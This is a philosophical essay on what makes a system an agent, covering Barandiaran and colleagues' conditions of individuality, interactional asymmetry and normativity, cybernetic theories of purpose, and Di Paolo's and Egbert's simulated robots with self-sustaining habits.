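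Engineers can work with this definition, but they can't use it to decide whether a robot acts. It uses "acting" without explaining it, and the phrase "can be viewed as" leaves the decision to the observer. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) review a range of definitions and find that most also rely on intuitive notions of sensing, action or goals. One requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", which is closer to what they want but doesn't explain what makes an agenda the agent's own.

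They take the common core of these definitions to be a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they derive three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system's activity answers to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail.

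Each condition is necessary, they argue, and the three together are sufficient.

### Individuality and the regress of observers

Anyone can group some objects together and call them a system. The table, pen, paper, computer and lamp in an office make up a "workplace" only because somebody works there. A clock's parts are attached to one another, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on what people use clocks for. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call robots agents only because the parts form a single moving object and the whole performs in a way that its designer finds useful or coherent. Stapleton and Froese add that roboticists change what they count as the system to suit the project. They may choose one robot, a swarm of robots, or a robot together with its environment.

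The argument for requiring more than an observer's judgment is a regress. If a robot is a distinct individual only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must be an individual too. If the observer's individuality also depends on being observed, we need a second observer, then a third, without end. Only something that distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer can stop the regress, and Barandiaran and colleagues follow Jonas in thinking that organisms do this. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) still uses the argument.

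The regress shows that not every individual can owe its identity to an observer, but some agents still could. A robot might owe its identity to an engineer whose own identity rests on metabolism, and the regress would then stop after one step. To exclude the robot, Barandiaran and colleagues need the plausible but separate premise that a thing whose boundaries are drawn by someone else has no self from which an action could start.

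*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) presents the opposite challenge. It argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, so whether something is an individual always depends on an observer's arbitrary choice. Barandiaran and colleagues have a test that could answer this. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the rest. A bacterium's production of its membrane passes, but the supply of sugar in the water fails because it affects the bacterium's network without depending on it. The test is much less arbitrary than drawing a line round a desk, though it leaves hard cases. For example, a beaver maintains its dam and the dam protects the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether surroundings that depend on an agent in this way count as part of it.

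A sharp boundary is not enough, however. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a software agent whose identity consists in holding a cryptographic key on a public blockchain, a shared record that anyone can check. The key identifies the agent and lets it persist as the same agent over time. But the paper distinguishes this from self-production, since the agent's activity does not help keep its own processes going.

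### What makes a system the source of a movement

An agent does not always supply most of the energy for its actions. A gliding bird controls its flight with slight movements of its wings, but it lets the wind carry it and spends very little energy of its own. One could instead look for statistical influence, by checking whether changes in the system regularly come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them. But this test has trouble distinguishing a person's dive off a cliff from an accidental fall, because gravity dominates both and they look much alike apart from a split second at the edge.

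Barandiaran and colleagues therefore choose a weaker notion than causing, which they call modulation. They write it as follows:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetric, since the change in each state depends on both. Q is the set of conditions under which the agent and environment interact, such as the rock under the diver's feet. The agent can change some of these conditions, p. In the third equation, the change in p during some interval T depends on the state of the agent, and there is no matching equation for the environment. The diver's muscles change S, the diver loses contact with the rock, and the interaction becomes free fall. The same muscle movements in a field would produce only a hop, so what someone does depends on the circumstances as well as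 on the body.

The environment can also change p by accident, for instance if the rock crumbles. Asymmetry requires the system to make such changes systematically and repeatedly, though not all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whether to write something as a condition or as an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice. Two modellers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same robot modulates anything.

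### Norms and four test cases

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual whose own muscles produce the tremor, but the tremor isn't something the person does. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this is because the tremor serves no norm of the person's own. Unlike a law of nature, a norm is something a person can fail to meet, as when someone reaches for a cup and misses.

Action requires asymmetry as well as a norm, meaning that the system itself must regulate its interaction with its environment. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's body gets what it needs, but the cat is the one acting. The norms must come from the system rather than only from an observer, and in the basic case they come from the conditions it must maintain to go on existing. Together, these conditions define an agent as an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment,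 where "adaptively" means that the changes help to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

The table applies the conditions to four cases with which Barandiaran and colleagues open their discussion.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera robot avoiding walls | no | only in a weak sense | no | no |
| Bird gliding to a perch | yes | yes | yes | yes |
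| Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Protocell pumping ions | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Khepera robot's controller changes the speed of its wheels, so one could say that the robot modulates its contact with the arena. But its wheels, chassis and battery don't sustain one another, and the rule against hitting walls comes from the programmer. Better steering wouldn't change either of these facts. When the wind provides most of the energy for a bird's flight, the bird still controls the flight, and where it ends up matters to it.

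The protocell, a very simple cell-like system that produces its own membrane, is the most surprising of the four agents. If water flows in by osmosis until the membrane bursts, that is something that happens to the protocell rather than something it does. If it pumps ions out and adjusts its membrane in ways that keep its internal concentrations within the range it needs, it meets all three conditions, even though it has no nervous system and no understanding of what it is doing. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is closer to the everyday idea of action, and *Transforming Agency* (2024) calls it a widely accepted paradigm.

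Reflexes are harder to classify. When someone touches a hot pan, a circuit through the spinal cord pulls the hand away before the person decides to move. The movement protects the body, so it seems to serve a norm, but a local mechanism produces it. Barandiaran and colleagues want the agent as a whole to drive its actions, and they list the reflex among their unsolved problems.

They hold that being alive is sufficient for agency in conditions that call for regulation, but not necessary. The processes that sustain one another could be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. This view also helps explain human action. A hunger striker deliberately harms their body, so metabolism can't be the only source of the norms by which people act. The strike may, however, sustain the striker's identity as a member of a movement. Stapleton and Froese, by contrast, hold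 that every genuine agent has a biological body. If they are right, no improvement in the Khepera's organisation would make it an agent unless it also gave the robot a biological body.

### Feedback and the homing torpedo

A wheeled robot could easily satisfy a much simpler account of purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In negative feedback, a system's distance from a goal determines its next action, and that action reduces the distance. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

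Rosenblueth and colleagues regarded only some machines as purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final state towards which it works. A person can fire a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. They called the purpose of a target-seeking torpedo intrinsic, because signals from the target correct its course. They asked only how output relates to input, so the same classification covered machines and animals. The theory also suggested an explanation for a symptom of damage to the cerebellum. When a patient with this damage lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, like a machine that overcorrects its errors. Unlike a person with a Parkinson's tremor, this patient is trying to do something and failing, and the theory explains the failure well.

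Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of purpose works less well for a gliding bird. They classed behaviour as active only if the object supplies the energy, so they counted a bird's soaring flight as passive. Because they looked for purpose only within active behaviour, they could not count soaring as purposeful.

Jonas's main objection was that the torpedo has no centre of concern. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) sets out a further argument that Jonas built on the example of a ship's pilot. While a human being steers the ship, we locate the purpose in the pilot and not in the ship. If an automatic mechanism replaces the pilot, then on the feedback theory the purpose belongs to the whole arrangement of sensor, steering gear and the connection between them. But then the human pilot and the ship should also have formed a single purposive whole, which Jonas found absurd. If the theorist answers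 that the purpose is in the mechanism, just as it was in the pilot, that leaves out why the pilot was steering. Holding a course is a means to some further end, perhaps the pilot's own or perhaps a commander's, which would need explaining in turn. For Jonas, this series stops only at beings with ends of their own, the most basic of which is to stay alive.

Like the regress of observers, this argument proves less than it may seem to. It shows only that some purposes must be original. A theorist could still say that the torpedo has a purpose it got from its makers, but would have to stop calling that purpose "intrinsic". Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to have used the word to mean that seeking a goal is built into how the torpedo works, which is true. But it doesn't follow that the goal belongs to the torpedo, which is what Jonas meant by the word.

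Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* still defends the feedback theory, arguing that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control what they perceive. An enactivist could accept much of this but ask where each system gets its target value. A householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but nobody sets the human body to about 37 degrees. If the body's temperature strays too far from that value, the person dies, and the regulating mechanism with them. Organisms also change their targets, as when the body raises its temperature to fight an infection. Nahas finds a similar point in the work of the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who saw stability as a means that organisms use and sometimes abandon.

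### Why light means nothing to a Braitenberg vehicle

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg illustrated the feedback theory with imaginary vehicles. One has two light sensors at the front, each of which drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 8 and the right sensor 5. The right wheel then turns at speed 8 and the left at speed 5, so the vehicle swings left towards the lamp and speeds up as the light gets stronger. Onlookers readily call it aggressive. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, and appears afraid.

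Di Paolo asked in 2003 why light means nothing to a vehicle that steers toward it. The vehicle has a closed loop, since its movements change what its sensors receive and the sensors change how it moves. But reaching the lamp does not affect whether the vehicle continues to exist. If someone swapped the two wires from its sensors to its motors, it would flee the light without anything in it going wrong. By contrast, a bacterium whose response to sugar was reversed would be more likely to starve.

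An engineer might add an internal signal for low battery charge, call it "hunger", and have the vehicle seek the lamp only when the signal is high. As with the hunger and thirst inputs that Froese and Ziemke discuss, the name comes only from the observer, and the controller would work the same way if the signal were called "boredom". Putting a charger under the lamp would add more than a label, because the vehicle would then have to reach the lamp to keep moving. But a flat battery would not destroy the vehicle, just as it would not destroy the battery robot in the table of energy stores.

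Another proposal is a value module, a component that scores events as good or bad and adjusts the robot's behaviour or learning to match. The reward signal in reinforcement learning is similar. Froese and Ziemke object that storing values from outside in a robot does not make them the robot's own. More exactly, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a part that regulates the others by a fixed norm, regardless of their state, acts as an external constraint on the system even if it is inside the robot. An engineer could reverse the module's scores so that the robot sought out collisions, and no other part of the robot depends on the original scores.

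A defender of value modules can point out that brains also contain circuits that mark outcomes as rewarding, and that drugs can take them over. But a drug user's body has needs that don't depend on these circuits, so the circuits can mark something as rewarding when it is bad for the user. When a robot's module marks the wrong outcome as rewarding, the outcome is usually wrong only because it isn't what the designer wanted. This suggests that a module could be part of a real agent, as long as it isn't the only source of the agent's norms.

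### Acting for a reason

On the standard view, an action is a movement that the agent's reasons cause or explain. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers of action have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone pumping water can give a reason, such as "to fill the tank", while someone who jumped when a door banged can only give a cause. Anscombe added that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are also causes, and that a reason combines a wish for something with a belief about how to get it. When someone flips a switch to get light, the wish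 for light and the belief that the switch will provide it cause the movement. If flipping the switch also alerts a burglar, the person has alerted the burglar unintentionally. Davidson held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, such as "flipping the switch".

Davidson also saw that a movement caused by a person's wish and belief is an action only if they cause it in the right way. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

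On Davidson's account, a robot would act only if something like beliefs and wishes produced its movements in the right way. A delivery robot with a map and a destination seems to come close. It turns left because its map shows that the corridor ahead is blocked, and it does so even if the map is wrong, much as a mistaken person would. A functionalist can say that the stored map is a belief if it plays a belief's causal role. Davidson set a much stricter condition, arguing that only a creature that can interpret another's speech has beliefs. On Anscombe's account, the robot would have to know what it was doing, and printing out a log would not be enough.

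The two approaches disagree about both the bacterium and the delivery robot. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a bacterium acts, but it has no reasons. The robot may have reasons if functionalists are right about belief, but it fails the three conditions. Enactivists can say that having reasons is a late and sophisticated form of agency, which presupposes someone for whom things matter. The reasons theorist can reply that the bacterium merely regulates itself, and that calling this an action is as much of a stretch as calling a thermostat an agent.

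### Does the definition go in a circle?

Manzotti and Chella's *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* (2018) argues that enactivists can't distinguish actions from mere movements without referring to a subject. Enactivists explain perception and experience in terms of action. But if an action is a movement by a subject with intentions and understanding, this explanation already assumes a conscious subject. The paper's main target is Noë, who wrote that perceiving is a way of acting.

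The circularity objection is less effective against the three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that their definition is not circular, and its terms support them. It refers to processes that depend on one another, constraints on an interaction, and changes that help keep some of the processes going, none of which presupposes an agent or a conscious subject. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) criticizes their proposal for still referring to notions such as perception, action and intentionality. That criticism fits the informal conditions better than the final definition, which replaces "doing something" with modulation.

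Manzotti and Chella also object to enactivists who ground the mind in the living organism. They say this only shifts the burden of explanation, because nobody has shown why life should be special now that biologists have given up vital forces. Enactivists don't appeal to vital forces, and they can point to a definite difference in organisation between a cell and a Khepera robot. But that difference explains at most how something can have a goal, not why there is anything it is like to pursue one. A definition that avoids circularity by leaving out the conscious subject can't explain consciousness without a further argument.

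Barandiaran and colleagues aim for a definition of agency that someone could apply almost automatically to a mathematical model with unlabelled variables to find the agent, its environment and its norms. They say their definition is not yet complete, and until it meets this standard, an observer's judgement still plays some part in deciding what counts as an agent.

### Goals that evolution installed

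If a robot's goals are not its own because an engineer put them there, then people's goals seem not to be their own either. Natural selection gave people hunger, fear and the wish for company, and nobody chose them. Nahas recounts a similar view from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held in 1974 that organisms owe their goal-directedness to a genetic program that natural selection produced and each organism carries out. On that view, a robot and an animal both run programs they did not write, and the only difference is that an engineer wrote the robot's and natural selection produced the animal's.

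An enactivist could answer that evolution, unlike an engineer, isn't an agent and has no purposes for an animal to serve. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the animal's goals are its own, because a goal that belongs to nobody else need not belong to the animal. The better reply distinguishes a norm's origin from what sustains it now. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that agents owe a great deal to evolution and to other agents, but what matters for them is that an existing organism keeps producing the system that has the needs. Sugar is good for a bacterium because of what the bacterium is doing now, whatever its ancestors did.

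This reply implies that design does not by itself disqualify a machine, which some enactivists may not welcome. If chemists built a bacterium molecule by molecule to their own plan, it would have needs of its own as soon as it began to maintain itself. A million years of selection for better vacuum cleaners would not give them needs of their own, unless the selection also produced one that maintained itself.

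A honeybee's sting is harder to fit into the three conditions. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because the barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of its abdomen. Stinging looks like an action, and it can succeed or fail, but it does not help the bee stay alive. Evolution easily explains stinging, since it helps the worker's relatives in the hive survive. One could treat the colony as the system whose continuation sets the norm, but then the sting seems to be the colony's action more than the bee's.

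## Whether self-sustaining habits could give a robot something at stake

Bourgine and Stewart (2004) count the table-top robot as cognitive without requiring it to be alive. Bourgine (2010) holds that a system can be either cognitive or autopoietic without being the other. Froese and Ziemke would reply that even a fall that broke the robot would be a loss only to the experimenter, because the robot did nothing to make or maintain its body.

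One way to answer them would be to build a machine that makes and maintains its own body, but this is very hard. Ezequiel Di Paolo has explored a different approach since the early 2000s. He suggests that a habit can sustain itself, much as a metabolism does. A robot with such a habit might have a way of life to preserve without being alive.

### Why a habit might be enough

The argument starts from the definition in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007), which calls a system autonomous if it consists of several processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". Metabolism fits this definition, but because the definition doesn't mention chemistry, other things might fit it too.

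The next premise is that some patterns of behaviour do fit. Someone who crosses a field by the same route every day wears a path in the grass. The path makes that route easier to take the next day, but the grass grows back if the walks stop. Di Paolo thinks that performing a habit similarly maintains the conditions for performing it again, through changes in the nervous system, the body and the surroundings.

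The last premise is that anything that sustains itself in this way has its own norm, because some events help it to continue and others threaten it. A robot with such a habit would then have a norm that no designer had specified, even if its body came from a factory. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that there may be ways to create artificial autonomy that "do not require building a fully autopoietic artificial system". They take no position on whether any non-living system is actually autonomous.

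Smoking shows why one might want norms of this kind. The habit harms the smoker's body, so metabolic needs can't explain why it persists. But not everything people learn by practice decays when they stop. Many adults can still ride a bicycle after twenty years without one. A defender can distinguish the skill of cycling, which lasts, from the habit of cycling to work, which soon lapses. This distinction seems right, but it means that only some of what we loosely call habits are precarious in the required sense.

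### People who adapted to reversed vision

Di Paolo draws support from experiments that the psychologist Ivo Kohler ran in Innsbruck around 1950. For days or weeks, Kohler had people wear goggles that turned their view upside down or swapped left and right. At first they stumbled and reached the wrong way, but in time they moved about almost normally, and some could ride a bicycle. The recovery was uneven, and someone wearing the left-right goggles could see a car on the correct side of the road while its number plate still looked like mirror writing.

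In another of Kohler's experiments, the left half of each goggle lens was blue and the right half yellow. After some weeks the wearers hardly noticed the tints. Once they took the goggles off, things looked yellowish when they turned their eyes left and bluish when they turned them right.

None of these changes threatened anyone's survival. The wearers had people to help them and could take the goggles off, and the coloured lenses barely affected what they could do. So danger does not easily explain why they adapted. In Di Paolo's view, the goggles disrupted the wearers' usual ways of dealing with the world, and the wearers adapted by restoring those ways or building new ones.

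Kohler's wearers may have adapted to the reversing goggles simply because they wanted to pour tea without spilling it and kept trying until they could. Even if this doesn't explain the coloured lenses, it points to a limit in the evidence, because all the wearers were alive and had plenty of other concerns. The experiments support the claim that a living creature has norms beyond survival, but they don't show that such norms could exist in something that isn't alive.

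It is also a puzzle how people adapt to a reversed view at all. *Adapting to inversion of the visual field* (Lillicrap, Moreno-Briseño, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) starts from the fact that people adapt within minutes to prisms that shift their view to one side but need weeks to adapt to an inverted view. With a shifted view, someone who misses a target by 10 cm can correct the error in the usual way and get closer on the next attempt. With a reversed view, the usual correction goes in the wrong direction. A hand that is 10 cm too far left appears to be too far right, so the person moves it further left and misses by more. More practice with the old rule for making corrections makes things worse, so the person has to change the rule. In the study, people's pointing got worse at first and then improved unevenly, and it was still unstable after eight days.

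### Ashby's second feedback loop

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a mechanism that can change its own rule. He began with an animal's essential variables, such as its temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for the animal to live. One feedback loop runs between the animal and its surroundings. The animal senses and moves, and its movements change what it senses next.

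A second, slower loop runs through the essential variables. It does nothing while they stay within their limits. When one of them leaves its limits, the second loop changes how sensing leads to movement, and it keeps making changes until the variable returns. These changes can be random, because the system keeps whichever arrangement works. Ashby called a system with both loops ultrastable.

Ashby built the homeostat in the late 1940s to demonstrate this. It had four connected units, each with a swinging magnet. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch gave that unit a new setting, one of 25 that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If someone reversed one of the connections, the magnets would swing out of range and the switches would step until the machine was stable again.

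Ultrastability thus offers a solution to the problem of the goggles, since a system with the wrong rule can drop it without working out what went wrong. But a random search may take a very long time in a system with many parts. The homeostat also isn't damaged when it exceeds its limits and its magnets rest against the stops, whereas an animal dies if its temperature rises too far.

### A robot with its light sensors swapped

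Di Paolo's 2000 paper, *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, combined Ashby's idea with the goggle experiments. His simulated robot had two light sensors and two motors, connected by a network of eight artificial neurons. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* describes the simulation as a minimal version of an experiment with distorting spectacles that the psychologist James Taylor reported in 1962.

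Each neuron follows a standard equation:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + Iᵢ

zⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(yⱼ + bⱼ))

Here yᵢ is the internal state of neuron i, loosely comparable to the voltage of a real neuron, and τᵢ determines how slowly it changes. The term −yᵢ pulls the state back towards zero. The sum is the total input from the other neurons, where wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and Iᵢ is any input from a light sensor. The second equation converts a neuron's state into a firing rate z between 0 and 1, and b is a bias that makes the neuron more or less ready to fire.

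Di Paolo gave every neuron a range of acceptable firing rates, and its connections stayed fixed while it fired within that range. If the range is 0.12 to 0.88, a neuron with y + b = 3 fires at about 0.95, which is too high, so its connections begin to change. If the changes bring y + b down to 1, the neuron fires at about 0.73 and the changes stop. This is Ashby's second loop, with firing rates in place of temperature and blood sugar. The changes are less random than the homeostat's because they follow rules that depend on how active the connected neurons are.

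An evolutionary program then bred the robots. It scored them only on how well they approached a long series of lights and how well their neurons' firing stayed within bounds, and it used the better ones, with small variations, for the next generation. All the robots had normal vision during this process, with no sensors swapped.

Di Paolo then swapped the evolved robots' left and right sensors. The robots could no longer reach the lights, because turns that would once have brought them closer now took them further away. In most cases the swap also drove neurons out of their bounds, and the neurons' connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots started to approach lights again. They also eventually adapted when Di Paolo drastically altered the strength of their motors or the sensitivity of their sensors.

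The robot's connections change in response to firing rates, not light, so it could in principle keep all eight neurons firing within bounds by sitting still in a dark corner. Its recovery of the old behaviour depends on a link created by evolution, since the surviving designs were those in which seeking light and firing within bounds went together. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) write in *Toward Spinozist Robotics* that when the neurons return to their bounds, the robot will very likely recover its behaviour, "though not necessarily".

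Di Paolo called the results preliminary, and they come from a simple simulated world. Still, when he swapped the robot's sensors, something inside it failed to meet a standard built into it, and the robot changed until that standard was met. Nothing comparable goes wrong in a Braitenberg vehicle when someone swaps its wires. It remains an open question whether the standard in Di Paolo's robot was the robot's own.

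### From one behaviour to a preference

The robot from 2000 had only one thing to do. Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that most robots are likewise always either carrying out a task or recovering from an interruption to one. People and animals also have idle moments in which something new can catch their attention. For example, someone puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, notices that the garden needs work and goes out to do it. A creature that never finished with an activity would act compulsively, like a moth around a candle.

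This is a difficulty for the argument from habit, because a habit that only preserved itself would be more like the moth's behavior than a way of life. An agent needs several things it might do and a way of switching between them.

Iizuka and Di Paolo therefore gave a simulated robot two lights, A and B, and two regions of stable neural activity. Evolution linked each region to approaching one of the lights. While the activity stayed in one region, the robot kept going to one light and ignored the other. When a disturbance pushed the activity out of that region, the neural connections changed until it became stable again. If it settled in the other region, the robot went to the other light. Iizuka and Di Paolo call this a preference, meaning how firmly the robot keeps to a choice when something disturbs it. They contrast their robot, whose switches depended partly on its own history, with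 a humanoid that switched between two ways of handling a ball only when a person moved the ball.

Di Paolo and Iizuka also report a less successful model, in which the robot issued instructions to itself. They draw a methodological lesson from the model's fragility, which is that autonomy has to lie in how the whole system is organised and can't be supplied by one component. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo took the work on distorted vision further and asked whether habits could count as identities over and above the organism's.

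These later robots have richer behaviour, but their designers still chose the limits they keep to. Iizuka and Di Paolo acknowledge that, apart from considerations of symmetry, they placed the two stable regions arbitrarily. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that their models of self-generated goals do not come close to being autonomous, and regard them as tools for thinking about autonomy.

### A habit that nobody specified

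The next step was to let the robot form the pattern it would then preserve. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) replaced the neurons with what they call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, which works rather like the grass in the field.

At every moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor settings define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, this point traces a line, and the medium drops markers along it. Each marker records where the point was and which way it was heading. When the robot later comes near the same combination, the nearby markers push its motors to change as they changed before. They also draw the point towards places where markers are dense, so the robot tends to repeat what it has done.

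The markers fade unless the robot returns to them. Each has a weight w that changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 when the robot is exactly at the marker and falls quickly towards 0 with distance. A marker that the robot never revisits loses one unit of weight per unit of time. To hold a marker steady, the robot must spend about a tenth of its time right beside it. A pattern that the robot repeats often enough will thus keep the markers that cause the robot to repeat it.

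In one demonstration, an outside signal first drove a simulated robot back and forth near a light while the medium recorded the movement. When the signal stopped, the medium controlled the robot and the movement continued. In other runs, habits formed without any training. The habit depends on the robot's body and the light as well as the markers in the medium. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, compared robots with different senses and found that the habits of robots that could see resembled one another more than they resembled those of robots that could hear.

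Here the designers wrote the rule that makes habits possible, but they didn't choose which habits the robot would keep. This brings the model closer to meeting Froese and Ziemke's demand that a designer set up conditions in which an agent can form, and it answers part of the complaint against the table robot.

Egbert later tested a robot with this kind of medium against the three conditions of agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. He argued that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals, and that they adapt to changes in their surroundings in ways that help them persist. To examine what sort of adaptation this is, he compared it with two ways bacteria find food. In one, receptors on the surface detect a chemical, and the bacterium swims towards it whether or not the chemical is benefiting it at the time. In the other, the bacterium's swimming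 depends on how well its metabolism is working.

The second kind is the better model for having something at stake, because the bacterium responds to its own condition. It isn't clear that the habits do. A marker that has lost weight has less influence relative to its neighbours, so a fading habit gives way more easily to a competing one. By contrast, the adaptive cell in the earlier table of energy stores started to search when its reserves ran low. Egbert's claim is about the whole pattern, which could adapt even if no single marker does, but the model as described looks better at persisting than at responding to danger. Woolford (2023) has since developed three further models of habits as self-maintaining entities and used them to control simulated robots.

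### Soft robots with bodies to protect

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed instead to give robots bodies that could easily be harmed. Engineers normally make robots tough, but Man and Damasio suggested soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect pressure, tears and other threats to its body. A learning system would connect these internal signals with what the robot saw and heard. The robot could then evaluate events by how they affected its body, which Man and Damasio thought might give it something like feelings.

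Their robot would preserve its body, whereas Egbert and Barandiaran's preserves a pattern of behaviour, so different objections apply to each. A puncture damages a soft robot whether or not anyone calls it "pain", while a low-battery signal counts as "hunger" only because someone calls it that. But the soft robot's body is made by other people, whereas the habit forms through the robot's own activity.

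Parts of such a body now exist. In 2025 Eric Markvicka's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln demonstrated an artificial muscle that finds and repairs its own punctures. Its bottom layer is silicone containing tiny droplets of liquid metal. A puncture bursts the droplets around the hole, and the metal joins into a path that conducts electricity. The system detects the path and sends a current through it. The heat from the current melts the plastic layer above, which seals the hole. A further current then breaks up the path so that the muscle can detect the next puncture.

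This goes well beyond a robot that only reports damage, but the muscle doesn't yet do what Man and Damasio had in mind. It repairs a hole but doesn't steer the robot away from sharp objects afterwards. Punctures can ruin it, but it keeps its shape when the power is off and doesn't need to do anything to continue existing, so it is fragile rather than precarious. To meet the enactivists' demand, a soft robot would need a body that decayed unless the robot kept renewing it.

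### Who set the bounds?

In Di Paolo's simulation of 2000, the experimenter chose the range in which the robots' simulated neurons should fire. If he had chosen 0.3 to 0.6 instead, evolution would probably have produced robots that kept to that range, and neither range would have been better for them. A real neuron can die if it is overexcited for too long, whereas a simulated neuron that fires at 0.95 for an hour comes to no harm. Its connections change, but only because the program changes them.

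Something about a real neuron now makes its limits matter, whereas the simulated neuron's limit could be anywhere. This difference answers a defender who asks why an experimenter's choice of limit is any worse than evolution's. As with goals that evolution installed, a limit counts if something about the system now makes it matter.

Egbert and Barandiaran's habit does better, because its own repetition determines the pattern to be preserved. But its markers, like the membrane of the simulated cell, decay only because the program applies a rule. If a programmer deleted that rule, the markers would last forever without any help from the habit. This is a serious problem for Di Paolo, who requires precariousness, because a program's rules keep running regardless of the pattern they produce. Running the program in a physical robot would not change this, but using a material that really degraded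 with disuse, as the grass path does, might.

### Flames, whirlpools and whose loss it is

If everything that sustains itself had something at stake, a candle flame would. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the heat vaporises it. The vapour then burns and produces more heat. These processes depend on one another and stop if someone separates them. The flame exists only while it burns. A whirlpool in a draining bath also lasts only while it moves, but it is a weaker example because the flow of water to the plughole mostly keeps it going.

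Enactivists can exclude both because neither is adaptive. A candle flame burns in the same way until the wax runs out. It may recover from a slight draught, but only as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. This is a good reply, and it means that robots must meet a hard standard too. A habit that returns to its old course after a disturbance has done no more than the flame. To be adaptive, it must also behave differently when it is in danger of ending, which is why Egbert's comparison with bacteria matters so much.

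Some philosophers would deny that even living things have purposes. *Living systems* defends the original theory of autopoiesis, which describes living things without goals or norms, and finds a tension in the enactivists' attempt to add these. On that view, neither a bacterium nor a habit has any more purpose than a flame does. Someone who holds it has no need to look for stakes in robots, but must explain why starvation seems so clearly bad for an animal if it is not.

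Even if a robot's habit of circling a lamp is adaptive, it's unclear who loses anything when the habit ends. When a smoker gives up, the habit ends, and this is usually good for the smoker. Di Paolo accepts that habits are never bad for themselves, only for some other identity, such as the body or the person. If the habit is the loser, then a robot with five habits contains five parties with interests, some of them opposed, and it's hard to believe in any of them. If the robot is the loser, it must be something more than the habit, something for which the habit was worth keeping. A human being has a living body and a place among other people, whereas the simulated robot has only the habit and some hardware that will work equally well without it.

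The most promising reply is that a self could consist of many habits that support one another. A person's habits of cooking, shopping and eating with friends each give occasion for the others and would probably lapse without them. If a robot had a large enough network of such habits, the end of one could damage the rest, which would be a loss for the self they make up. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) describe the several habits that each of their robots developed as an ecology. But those habits took turns, which does not show that they depended on one another as the reply requires.

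## What separates perceiving from registering a signal

Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot needs readings from its light sensors to keep its habit going, but that doesn't mean it sees the lamp. A photographer's light meter also registers light, and nobody thinks it sees. Perceiving must involve more than having an inner state that varies with something outside, and the main theories disagree about what else is needed.

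The most familiar answer is that a perceiver builds an inner model of the scene. Light from a plate on a table forms an image in each eye, and the brain uses the two images to construct a description of a round white plate at a certain distance. Much of computer vision works the same way, turning a camera image into a list of objects and their positions. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, object that such a model wouldn't explain why anybody sees. Even if neuroscientists found a map of the scene in the brain, or a rhythm of brain activity that always accompanied seeing, we could still ask why either should give anyone an experience of a plate.

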